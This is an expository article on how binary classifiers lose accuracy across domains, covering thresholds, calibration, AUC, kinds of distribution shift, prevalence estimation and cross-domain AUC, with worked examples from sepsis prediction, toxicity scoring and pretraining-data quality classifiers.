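# How classifiers lose accuracy between domains, and how to measure and correct the shift

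## Scores, thresholds and domains

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, positive and negative. The positives might be patients about to develop sepsis, web pages good enough to train a language model on, or images that break a content policy. Most classifiers use a function learned from labelled examples to give each input a numerical score. A higher score means that the input is more likely to be positive. The classifier labels an input positive if its score is at or above a threshold, and negative otherwise. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) writes this decision as the sign of s(x) − t, where s(x) is the score of input x and t is the threshold.

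People usually choose a classifier's threshold on data from one domain, meaning a data source or setting with its own distribution of inputs and labels. When they use the classifier in another domain, the same score can correspond to a different probability that the label applies, so the classifier makes more mistakes even though it hasn't changed.

In *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, Tasche (2025) requires only that a score rank inputs, so that a high score suggests a high likelihood of a positive label. The score need not be a probability. It can run from 0 to 100 or have no upper or lower limit.

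### What a threshold does in one domain

Domain A is an invented source of inputs with a prevalence of 0.1, meaning that one input in ten is positive. The scores of A's negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of its positives follow N(2,1). These are A's class-conditional score distributions. They overlap, so any threshold will result in some errors. Suppose the threshold is 1.645.

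Out of 10,000 inputs from A, 9,000 are negative and 1,000 are positive. About 450 of the negatives score at or above the threshold of 1.645, which makes the false positive rate (FPR) 5%. About 639 of the positives also do, which makes the recall 64%. (Recall is also called the true positive rate or, in medical papers, sensitivity.) Of the 1,089 inputs at or above the threshold, 639 are positive, which makes the precision 59%.

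FPR looks only at negatives and recall only at positives, so a change in the mix of the two classes leaves both alone. Precision depends on the mix. Writing π for the prevalence,

precision = π · recall / [π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR].

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held recall at 80% and FPR at 10% while lowering the prevalence from one in two to one in a thousand. Precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008. When positives are rare, almost all of a classifier's alarms can be false even if its rates on both classes are respectable.

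### Ranking, calibration and quantiles

The three rates describe one threshold. Plotting recall against FPR at every threshold describes the scores as a whole. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interpreted the AUC as most people now do, as the probability that a random diseased subject ranks above a random healthy one. More generally, it is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half.

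*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves in a few lines of calculus that the area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Moving along the FPR axis means moving through the negatives in order of score. At a negative with score t, the height of the curve is the share of positives that score above t. The area averages this share over all the negatives, which gives the probability. In domain A, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative score is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. A's AUC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, which is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) ≈ 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) that lies below z.

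The AUC calculation uses neither the threshold nor the prevalence. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated every negative score 99 times, which cut the prevalence from 50% to 1%. The AUC was 0.866 before and after.

AUC also ignores the size of the scores, since it uses only their order. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes calibration, which does depend on the size of the scores, as the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the strict condition as E[y | P(x) = p] = p for every predicted value p, where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. For example, 30% of all inputs with a predicted probability of 0.3 must be positive. A much weaker condition, average calibration, requires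 only that the mean prediction match the overall share of positives.

A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Baygin and colleagues started with 5,000 predictions that were well calibrated by construction, then halved or doubled their log-odds. The AUC was 0.825 in all three versions, but the average gap between predicted and observed frequency rose from 0.013 to 0.106 when the log-odds were halved and to 0.094 when they were doubled.

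People who ask what a score means usually want to know what share of the inputs at that score is positive. The calibration curve gives this share, P(y=1|s), for every score s. The curve can be used even when raw scores are not probabilities, as in domain A, where they can be greater than 1 (1.645, for example). In A, the share is 1.5% at a score of 0, 10% at 1, 45% at 2 and 86% at 3.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a set of scores takes a score and returns the share of the set at or below it. The quantile function takes a share and returns the lowest score at which the CDF reaches that share. The 0.95 quantile of A's negatives is 1.645, which is why a threshold of 1.645 gave a 5% FPR. A percentile is meaningful only when the population is specified. Among all of A's inputs, including positives, 1.645 is only at the 89th percentile, because positives tend to score higher.

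Quantiles matter in practice because operators often choose a rate first and then look up the score that gives it. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a security product that uses one score to block at an FPR of 0.1%, raise an alert at 1% and escalate at 10%. In domain A, those thresholds would be 3.09, 2.33 and 1.28, the matching quantiles of the negatives' scores, with recalls of 14%, 37% and 76%.

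The score at a given quantile also depends on the classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares several quality classifiers on French web documents. The top tenth of the documents began at a score of 0.045 with the French classifier, 0.048 with the one for Romance languages and 0.027 with the one for Nordic languages. The Nordic classifier identified the good documents effectively despite its lower cutoff.

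### What counts as a domain

A domain is a joint distribution of inputs and labels. The source domain is where the classifier was fitted or its threshold was set, and the target domain is the new one where it is used. The usual difficulty, as Tasche describes it, is that the target domain's inputs can be observed but its labels arrive late or never. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift, and there are several named kinds.

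Two hospitals can be different domains, and the threshold that gives a certain recall at one may not give it at the other. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 is a commercial tool that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems and found the threshold that gave 60% recall in each system. It was 14 at the University of Michigan's academic medical center and 35 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Using MetroHealth's threshold at Michigan would have missed more sepsis cases. Baseline sepsis incidence was 5.9% at Michigan and 2.2% at MetroHealth, and the model also ranked patients by risk less accurately at Michigan, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.92.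 Each site ran a version of the model fine-tuned on its own past patients, so some of the gap between the thresholds may come from differences between the models rather than between the hospitals.

Scores can also shift when the domains are languages. Developers of language models use quality classifiers to select training text from the web, and most of these classifiers were first built for English. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) built a multilingual version of one and compared its scores on ordinary web pages with its scores on synthetic encyclopedia-style text. Scores were lower for languages missing from its training data, such as Basque, but the classifier still distinguished the two kinds of text. A single threshold for all languages would therefore tend to exclude Basque pages that are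 as good as the English pages it keeps. Sabolčec and colleagues avoid this by keeping the top 10% of each language, which gives each language its own threshold.

The third case is a content filter that sees two streams of traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports a test on two image-safety benchmarks, which can stand in for the two streams. The thresholds were set on the training part of one benchmark, UnsafeBench, for a target FPR of 5%. On UnsafeBench's own test images, the FPR averaged 5.1% with one scoring method and 6.0% with another. On the other benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, the same thresholds gave 19.5% and 17.4%, so a filter meant to stop one harmless input in twenty would have stopped nearly one in five.

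Outside a benchmark, nobody has the labels to compute such rates, and an operator may see only how much the filter flags. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, all of which are collections of chatbot conversations. The higher rate in WildChat could mean that its users are twice as abusive, or only that its harmless messages score higher.

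### One score in four domains

In real data, several of these differences tend to occur together, as they did in the two hospitals. Three invented target domains show them separately. All three use the classifier from domain A and its threshold of 1.645 without changes.

Domain B is A with every score raised by 1, regardless of label. Its prevalence is still 10%. A negative offset would be one simple model of the Basque web pages. Domain C has the same class-conditional score distributions as A, but 40% of its inputs are positive, as in a hospital that admits sicker patients. Domain D has the same 10% prevalence and overall score distribution as A, but its scores are unrelated to the labels. Its positives and negatives both follow A's overall mixture, which is nine parts N(0,1) to one part N(2,1).

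Now take an input that scores exactly 1.645. How likely is it to be positive? Bayes' rule gives the answer from the prevalence π and the heights of the two class-conditional curves at that score, f₁ for positives and f₀ for negatives:

P(y=1|s) = π f₁(s) / [π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)].

In domain A the curve for positives, N(2,1), has a height of 0.3746 at 1.645, and the curve for negatives, N(0,1), has a height of 0.1031. Hence

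P(y=1|1.645) = 0.1 × 0.3746 / (0.1 × 0.3746 + 0.9 × 0.1031) = 0.0375 / 0.1303 ≈ 0.29.

This 29% is lower than the 59% precision at the same threshold because it applies only to inputs that just reach it. Precision is an average over all inputs at or above 1.645, including those scoring 3 or 4, which are almost certainly positive.

The same formula gives the other three values.

| Domain | Prevalence | Scores of negatives | Scores of positives | Chance of being positive at 1.645 |
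|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 10% | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 29% |
| B | 10% | N(1,1) | N(3,1) | 5% |
| C | 40% | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 71% |
| D | 10% | A's overall mixture | A's overall mixture | 10% |

In B, an input that scores 1.645 would have scored 0.645 in A, well within the range of most negatives. In C, the two curves have the same heights as in A, so a given score is equally strong evidence, but the prior odds of a positive are 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 9. In D, the two curves coincide, so their heights cancel and the chance of a positive equals the prevalence at every score.

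We can also hold the probability fixed and compare scores across domains. Suppose someone chose the threshold of 1.645 in A because a 29% chance of a true positive was just enough to justify acting. The same chance corresponds to a score of 2.645 in B and about 0.75 in C, but no score in D corresponds to it.

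## Kinds of distribution shift in the inputs and in the scores

The shifts in domains B, C and D are defined directly in terms of scores and labels. Real shifts begin with the inputs x and their labels y, and the classifier then turns the new inputs into scores. The standard names for kinds of shift refer to inputs and labels, and a property that holds for the inputs may not hold for the scores.

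The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

Both forms are always valid, but Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, match each to a causal direction. In credit card fraud, a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so x causes y and the first form is natural. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so y causes x and the second form is natural. The direction matters because a change in the world often alters how common a cause is without changing the link from cause to effect. From here on, P stands for probabilities in the source domain and Q for those in the target domain.

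### Shifts in inputs and labels

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)) but the chance of a positive at each input stays the same (Q(y|x) = P(y|x)). A covariate is an input variable. Storkey (2009), in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but a person who keeps the same habits should keep the same risk. Storkey knowingly leaves out passive smoking. If the ban also reduces passive smoking, the risk at a given personal habit falls, and the shift is no longer purely a covariate shift.

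*A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) includes a case that is harder to judge. Researchers fit a disease classifier to data from volunteers in a clinical study, and doctors then use it on the general public. Scott presumes that this is covariate shift. That is right if people volunteer because of traits that the classifier takes as inputs, such as age. But some may volunteer because they already have symptoms that nobody recorded. A volunteer is then more likely to have the disease than a member of the public with identical inputs, so P(y|x) differs between the two groups.

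Under label shift, also called prior shift, the prevalence changes but each class looks the same as before: Q(y) ≠ P(y) and Q(x|y) = P(x|y). The clear case is an outbreak of a familiar disease. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the probability of flu given a cough can rise while flu itself causes the same symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a cough and 20% of people without flu do. If 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability

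0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

If an outbreak raises the share with flu to 20%, the same cough means a 50% chance.

Now suppose the outbreak comes from a new strain that makes only 40% of its patients cough. The chance of flu given a cough is then 33%, but someone who corrected only for the new prevalence would still put it at 50%. The fact that diseases cause symptoms isn't enough to justify assuming label shift, because the symptoms also have to stay the same, and outbreaks of new strains are common.

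Label shift normally changes P(y|x), as the cough example shows, which rules out covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both assumptions can hold at once if the input determines the label with certainty. Otherwise, people have to choose between them, and Tasche (2023) warns in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that they cannot make this choice from data without target labels.

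Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift according to the direction of cause. If x causes y, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same; if y causes x, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same. For example, when a website rewrites its content policy overnight, the posts stay the same, but some that were acceptable become violations.

It is often hard to tell from the data whether two annotation teams apply different standards. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) studies the grading of hip osteoarthritis from X-rays, where two hospitals may use different thresholds for a more severe grade. The thesis separates the true state of the joint from the grade that a radiologist gives it, and defines annotation shift as a change in P(grade | true state). Researchers usually see only the image and the grade. If the second hospital's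 scanner makes the same joint look different, P(grade | image) changes even though both hospitals grade by the same standard.

Ianatchkova compares the images and grades of the two domains and tests a model from each domain on the other. In synthetic data and real radiographs, annotation shift produced lopsided errors that differed from those caused by changes in prevalence or imaging. Such errors can make different grading standards a plausible explanation, but they can't prove it without a better record of the true state, such as a biopsy or long follow-up.

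Often both factors change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such cases impossible to solve in 2012. Scott showed that some of them are manageable under an assumption called covariate shift with posterior drift (CSPD). "Posterior" here means the probability of a positive once the input is known. CSPD lets the inputs change freely, and also lets the posterior change, provided that

Q(y=1|x) = T(P(y=1|x))

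for some strictly increasing function T. In other words, if one input is more likely to be positive than another in the source domain, it is also more likely to be positive in the target domain.

A uniformly stricter team of annotators meets this condition, because it labels more posts as violations but ranks them in the same order. A team that tolerates swearing but is severe about threats doesn't, because it ranks some posts differently. Label shift always meets the condition, because it multiplies all the odds by the same constant, which preserves their order. In the flu outbreak, the overall odds of having flu rose from 1:19 to 1:4, so the odds for every combination of symptoms were multiplied by 4.75.

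CSPD is appealing because it can be used without knowing T. If an operator can review only 1% of the target inputs and wants to catch as many positives as possible, Scott proves that the optimal choice is the 1% with the highest source probability. Finding the cutoff requires unlabelled target inputs but no target labels. However, the proof concerns the true source probability P(y=1|x), and a classifier's score may rank inputs differently. Tasche (2025) also considers CSPD a strong assumption that may hold less often than one would hope, since it requires the source probability to contain all the information the inputs provide about the label in the target domain.

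### From inputs to scores

The scores and labels have a joint distribution too, and it factors in the same two ways, with s in place of x. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, examined methods that estimate prevalence from the scores of a classifier whose workings the user can't see. To use such a classifier in a new domain without new labels, one has to assume that something about the old domain still holds. The methods they examined make one of two assumptions:

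- The class-conditional score distributions are stable, Q(s|y) = P(s|y).
- The calibration curve is stable, Q(y|s) = P(y|s).

When the prevalence changes and the scores of the two classes overlap, the class-conditional score distributions and the calibration curve can't both stay the same. The odds of a positive at a given score are the prior odds times f₁/f₀, the ratio of the positive class's score density to the negative class's. If the prior odds change and this ratio doesn't, the calibration curve has to change.

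Wu and Resnick show that only one of two claims is true: that label shift in the inputs gives the first kind of stability, and that covariate shift gives the second.

Start with label shift. The share of positives that get a score s is the sum, over all inputs, of the chance that the input gets that score times the input's share among positives. The same goes for negatives, so

P(s|y) = Σₓ P(s|x) P(x|y).

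The first factor, strictly P(s|x,y), equals P(s|x) because the classifier computes s from x alone. P(s|x) is the same in both domains because the classifier hasn't changed, and P(x|y) is the same by the definition of label shift, so the class-conditional score distributions are also the same. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, makes the more general point that label shift still holds after any simplification of the inputs, such as dropping some variables or reducing them all to a yes-or-no prediction.

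For covariate shift, the corresponding sum is

P(y|s) = Σₓ P(y|x) P(x|s).

Under covariate shift, the first factor is fixed by definition, but the second, the mix of inputs that share a score, can change.

Wu and Resnick illustrate the problem with two kinds of input that get the same score. To put numbers on it, suppose that the inputs in domain A are comments, that positive means toxic, and that comments scoring exactly 1.645 are either insults or friendly swearing. Of the insults, 45% are toxic, and of the friendly swearing, 5%. Insults make up 60% of A's comments at this score, so the share of toxic comments is

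0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29,

which is A's calibration curve at 1.645. In a new forum where people mostly swear at their friends, insults make up only 20% of comments with this score. The share is now 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13. Insults are as likely to be toxic as before, and so is friendly swearing. The classifier hasn't changed either. But a score that meant 29% now means 13%, and other mixes could take it anywhere from 5% to 45%.

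The curve moved because the score gives the same value to inputs with different chances of being positive. If insults and friendly swearing with the same score had been equally likely to be toxic, changing their proportions wouldn't have moved the curve. A score is called sufficient if P(y|s) = P(y|x) for practically all inputs. Tasche proved in the 2022 paper that a score is sufficient if and only if its calibration curve stays the same under every covariate shift to a target whose inputs all occur in the source. The score here isn't sufficient, and keeping only the insults from domain A, which is a covariate shift, moves the toxic share at 1.645 from 29% to 45%. The same kind of selection can move the curve of any score that isn't sufficient.

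The curve may still stay the same for a particular target domain. Tasche's 2023 paper gives the exact condition: among source inputs with the same score, how much more or less common an input becomes must be unrelated to its label. The new forum fails this condition because the comments that became rarer were more likely to be toxic. If the forum had only replaced long comments with short ones, and both were equally likely to be toxic at each score, the curve would not have changed. Checking the condition requires estimating how the frequency of every kind of input has changed, which may be as hard as estimating P(y|x).

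Precision can change between domains even when the calibration curve doesn't. In A, 45% of inputs scoring 2 are positive, as are 86% of those scoring 3. Two domains with this same curve can have very different precision at the same threshold if high-scoring inputs are mostly around 2 in one domain and around 3 in the other. Wu and Resnick caution against estimating prevalence from thresholded decisions for this reason.

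### Placing the invented domains

Domain C has the same class-conditional score distributions as domain A but a different prevalence, so this is label shift at the level of scores. At every score, the odds of a positive are six times as high in C as in A.

Domain B meets neither stability assumption. Its prevalence is the same as A's, but its class-conditional distributions have moved, so it is concept shift under the definition for labels that cause inputs. That name is misleading here because the definition of a positive has not changed. Storkey's term for a change in measurement, "domain shift", describes B better. B is like a thermometer that reads one degree too high. Because the curves in this example are normal with equal spread, the odds of a positive at any given score in B are A's divided by about 7.4. B and C therefore both satisfy Scott's condition with the score as the input.

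Domain D fails that condition because its chance of a positive is 10% at every score. It differs from domain A only in how scores relate to labels, so this is concept shift under both definitions.

None of the three has a stable calibration curve. The curve would be stable if we discarded every input in A that scores below 0, as a low-compute filter in front of the main system might. Each remaining score would still correspond to the same probability that the input is positive. In the table, the rates are for the threshold of 1.645 and the AUC is for pairs within a domain.

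| Domain | What is the same as in A | AUC | FPR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 59% |
| A without scores below 0 | Calibration curve | 0.87 | 10% | 65% | 59% |
| B | Prevalence | 0.92 | 26% | 91% | 28% |
| C | Class-conditional score distributions | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 89% |
| D | Prevalence, overall score distribution | 0.50 | 11% | 11% | 10% |

Label shift changes the probability that an item with a given score is positive, and so changes the precision, but it doesn't change the AUC, FPR or recall. Tasche concludes that two domains with different AUCs can't differ by label shift alone. The offset in B also preserves the ranking within the domain, but it changes every rate at the fixed threshold. D loses the ranking itself, and no choice of threshold can restore it.

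In the filtered version of A, the least intuitive case, each score still corresponds to the same probability, so a threshold chosen because a 29% probability was just enough to justify acting is still right. Yet the FPR has doubled and the AUC has dropped, because the filter removed half of the negatives, all of them easy ones, leaving a harder population. Covariate shift can thus lower a classifier's measured performance even when its probabilities are correct.

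### Estimating prevalence, and toxic comments on three platforms

To estimate how common positives are in an unlabelled target domain, Wu and Resnick first label a sample from the source domain and fit a calibration curve to it. They combine the curve with the source's overall score distribution to get the joint distribution of scores and labels, then apply one part of that joint distribution to the target.

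If the calibration curve is stable, they apply it to every target score and average the resulting probabilities. If the class-conditional distributions are stable, they mix the two distributions in every possible proportion and keep the proportion that best fits the target's scores. They call this a mixture model.

The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal in the invented domains. In C, where 40% of inputs are positive, the mixture model gives the correct 40%, while averaging A's calibration curve over C's scores gives 22%. In B, where 10% are positive, the curve gives 26%. No mixture of A's two distributions fits B's scores exactly, but the one with the same average score has 60% positives. In D, both methods give the correct 10%, even though the scores there carry no information. D's scores look like A's, so neither method detects the shift.

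Assuming a stable calibration curve damps changes in the prevalence estimate, because the estimate is an average of probabilities from the old curve and must stay within that curve's range. For a weak classifier, the curve is nearly flat, so the range is narrow. Assuming stable class-conditional distributions instead amplifies changes. If positives and negatives have similar scores, only a large change in prevalence can account for a small change in the scores, and the estimate can reach 0% or 100%.

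Wu and Resnick measured both effects in simulations with 20,000 items per domain. The first and third rows use a strong classifier, and the others use a weak one.

| What was truly stable | Source prevalence | True target prevalence | Estimate from the curve | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional distributions | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Class-conditional distributions | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
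| Calibration curve | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

The right assumption about the shift worked with either classifier. The wrong one gave tolerable results with a strong classifier but disastrous results with a weak one, so a better classifier can reduce the harm from a wrong assumption.

They then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. To keep the platforms comparable, they took the same number of comments about each story from all three. The classifier was Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. The labelled sample had about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowdworkers judged each comment, and the majority vote set its label.

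Wu and Resnick found that the calibration curves differed between YouTube, Twitter/X and Reddit, even though the comments were on the same news stories. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two. On all three platforms, the scores were well above the true probabilities, so adding them up as if they were probabilities gave estimates of the toxic share that were far too high. With calibration, they estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

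The confidence intervals from sampling were narrow, but the gap between the estimates under the two assumptions was much wider. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X came out less toxic than Reddit if the class-conditional distributions were assumed stable, but more toxic if the calibration curve was.

A change to Perspective API in May 2022 gave some evidence about which assumption to trust. The new version gave many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a calibration curve for each version to the same labelled comments. The estimates based on the curve barely moved across the changeover, whereas the mixture estimates fell sharply. Comments are unlikely to have become much less toxic that same week, so they took this as a point in favour of a stable curve. The assumption also fits their view that the words of a social media comment cause readers to find it toxic.

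The evidence is suggestive at best, because a method that damps every change will give steady estimates through a real change in behaviour as well as through a change of classifier. Wu and Resnick offer two better checks. The first is to run two unrelated classifiers and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree. The second is to label another sample, from one of the target periods, and see directly which of the two properties has held.

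## Why a score can rank well within each domain and badly across them

Suppose domain B has the same examples as domain A, but with every score raised by 1. The order within each domain is the same, so both have an AUC of 0.92. Each AUC compares positives only with negatives from the same domain. If inputs from both domains share a threshold or a review queue, it also matters whether A's positives score higher than B's negatives, and neither AUC measures that.

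The cross-domain AUC, written AUC(a,b), is the probability that a random positive from domain a scores above a random negative from domain b, with ties counting half. Kallus and Zhou (2019) introduced it as xAUC in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* to compare demographic groups, but it can also compare hospitals, languages or websites.

### Splitting the pooled AUC

The pooled AUC is the AUC of all the domains' inputs taken together. To compute it, draw a random positive and a random negative from the pool. The positive comes from domain a with probability P(a|positive). The negative, an independent draw, comes from domain b with probability P(b|negative). Once both domains are known, the positive wins with probability AUC(a,b). Summing over every pair of domains gives

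pooled AUC = Σₐ Σ_b P(a|positive) · P(b|negative) · AUC(a,b).

When a and b are the same domain, the term is the ordinary within-domain AUC. Kallus and Zhou proved this formula six years before Sudjianto and Liu (2025) presented it as the first formal decomposition of its kind in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*.

If we pool A and B in equal parts, each of the four terms has a weight of ¼, because the two prevalences are equal. The same calculation as for A alone gives each AUC as Φ(d/√2), where d is the mean score of the positives minus that of the negatives.

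| Positives from | Negatives from | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 0.92 |
| A | B | 1 | 0.76 |
| B | A | 3 | 0.98 |
| B | B | 2 | 0.92 |

The average of the four is 0.90. A's positives score higher than B's negatives only 76% of the time, while B's positives score higher than A's negatives 98% of the time.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines closely related measures that compare one group with the rest of the data, called the background. Subgroup AUC uses only the group. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) pairs the background's positives with the group's negatives, and a low value means false positives are likely in the group. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) pairs the group's positives with the background's negatives, and a low value means false negatives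 are likely in the group. With B as the group and A as the background, subgroup AUC is 0.92, BPSN AUC is 0.76 and BNSP AUC is 0.98.

One test of these measures used an early version of Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, and 77,000 template sentences built around 50 identity terms. Half of the sentences were toxic. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the classifier separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly. The BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic background sentence more often than not. The developers later added training data to even out how often such words appeared in toxic comments, and the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91.

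These AUCs detect an offset only if it is large enough to put some negatives above some positives. Borkan and colleagues therefore also compare positives with positives and negatives with negatives. In one of their simulated examples, a group's scores are clearly higher than the background's, yet BPSN and BNSP AUC are 0.99 and 1.0 because the two classes' scores are so far apart.

### What a high pooled AUC can hide

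A pooled AUC of 0.90 would worry few people because it is only about 0.02 below the AUC within A or B. It stays high partly because B's offset lowers A's positives relative to B's negatives but raises B's positives relative to A's negatives, and partly because half of the comparisons are within a domain, where the offset has no effect. Even if B's offset were so large that every negative in B outscored every positive in A, the pooled AUC would still be (0.92 + 0 + 1 + 0.92)/4 = 0.71.

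Pooling A with D, whose scores are unrelated to its labels, also gives an AUC of exactly 0.71. Subtracting a constant would completely correct the huge offset, but no adjustment to D's scores would make them predict its labels. An operator can't tell from the pooled AUC alone which problem they have.

This problem is especially easy to miss in small domains. If A supplies only a tenth of the inputs, comparisons of A's positives with B's negatives make up 9% of the total, and the pooled AUC is 0.91. But 90% of the negatives now come from B, so a positive from A scores higher than a random pooled negative only 78% of the time. BPSN and BNSP AUC avoid this problem because group size doesn't affect them.

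Checking each domain's own AUC won't reveal the offset either. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a dataset for subgroups where a classifier does unusually badly or well. One of its measures is the AUC of the whole dataset minus the AUC within the subgroup. By that measure, B, with an AUC of 0.92, looks slightly better than the pool.

When a pooled AUC covers many domains, most of the positive-negative pairs it compares come from different domains. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that is perfect within every domain but ranks inputs from different domains by domain alone. With K domains of equal size and prevalence, the score orders half of the cross-domain pairs correctly, the same as chance. The pooled AUC is then ½ + 1/(2K), which is 0.75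 for two domains and 0.55 for ten.

Milder cases also occur in real data. One study used 11,019 answers that a language model gave on four question-answering benchmarks, and 35 methods of scoring how uncertain each answer was. A good method gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. In 66 comparisons between two methods, one method had the higher AUC on all four benchmarks but the lower pooled AUC for some mix of the four.

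The pooled AUC can also be high when the ranking within each domain is worthless. Take an equal mix of A and C, and suppose that a classifier gives every input from C a score of 1 and every input from A a score of 0. Within each domain every comparison is a tie, so both AUCs are 0.5. But C has a prevalence of 40%, so it holds 80% of the pool's positives and only 40% of its negatives. The pooled AUC is

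0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.70.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes a similar result for methods that predict whether AI agents will succeed at benchmark tasks. Assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty still produced a high AUC, although this method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

Whether cross-domain comparisons matter depends on how people use the scores. If each hospital ranks only its own patients, these comparisons are irrelevant. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) makes this point about models that classify whether people perform exercises correctly. It argues that pooled ranking, unlike ranking within one person, requires different people's scores to share an origin, and that neither measure is always the right one.

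### One transform for all domains, or one for each

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score doesn't change their order, so all four terms in the table stay the same, and so does the pooled AUC. A single increasing calibration curve that turns raw scores into probabilities is one such function. It can make the probabilities right on average for the pool, but a positive from A will still score below a negative from B 24% of the time.

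Applying a different increasing function to each domain's scores also preserves the order within each domain, but it can change the order between domains. Subtracting 1 from only B's scores brings all four terms and the pooled AUC to 0.92. In the study of uncertainty methods, Movahhedrad and colleagues used ranks to give each method the same distribution of scores on every benchmark, and all 66 reversals disappeared.

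Transforming each domain's scores separately can just as easily worsen the ranking across domains. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) studies classifiers that score several classes at once, where the classes correspond to domains. When a separate increasing function was applied to each class's scores, the pooled AUC was on average 0.072 below the weighted average of the within-class AUCs. Calibrating each domain on a small or unrepresentative sample could introduce a new offset between domains.

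### Where score offsets come from

A score offset is a shift in the scores of a whole domain that doesn't reflect a difference in the true labels. A classifier can acquire one by learning something that was true of its training data. Suppose that each input has some content c, which bears on the label, and a marker m, such as a page template or a scanner type, which shows where the input came from. If content and marker are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

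log-odds of a positive = log [P(c|y=1) / P(c|y=0)] + log [P(y=1|m) / P(y=0|m)].

The last term is the same for every input with that marker, regardless of the input's content. A well-trained classifier adds it because the marker predicts the label in the training data. If the marker doesn't predict the label where people use the classifier, the term becomes an offset. Researchers call a marker like this a shortcut.

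In domain A, the log-odds of a positive rise by 2 for every point of score. B's offset of 1 point would therefore arise if the odds of a positive in the training data had been e² ≈ 7.4 times as high for inputs in B's format as for inputs in A's.

A document's format can affect its score. Many developers select training text for language models with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates the educational value of web pages from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The classifier's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it rose in each of the 26 subject areas they checked. The mean scores from two similar classifiers rose more, by about 0.4 points.

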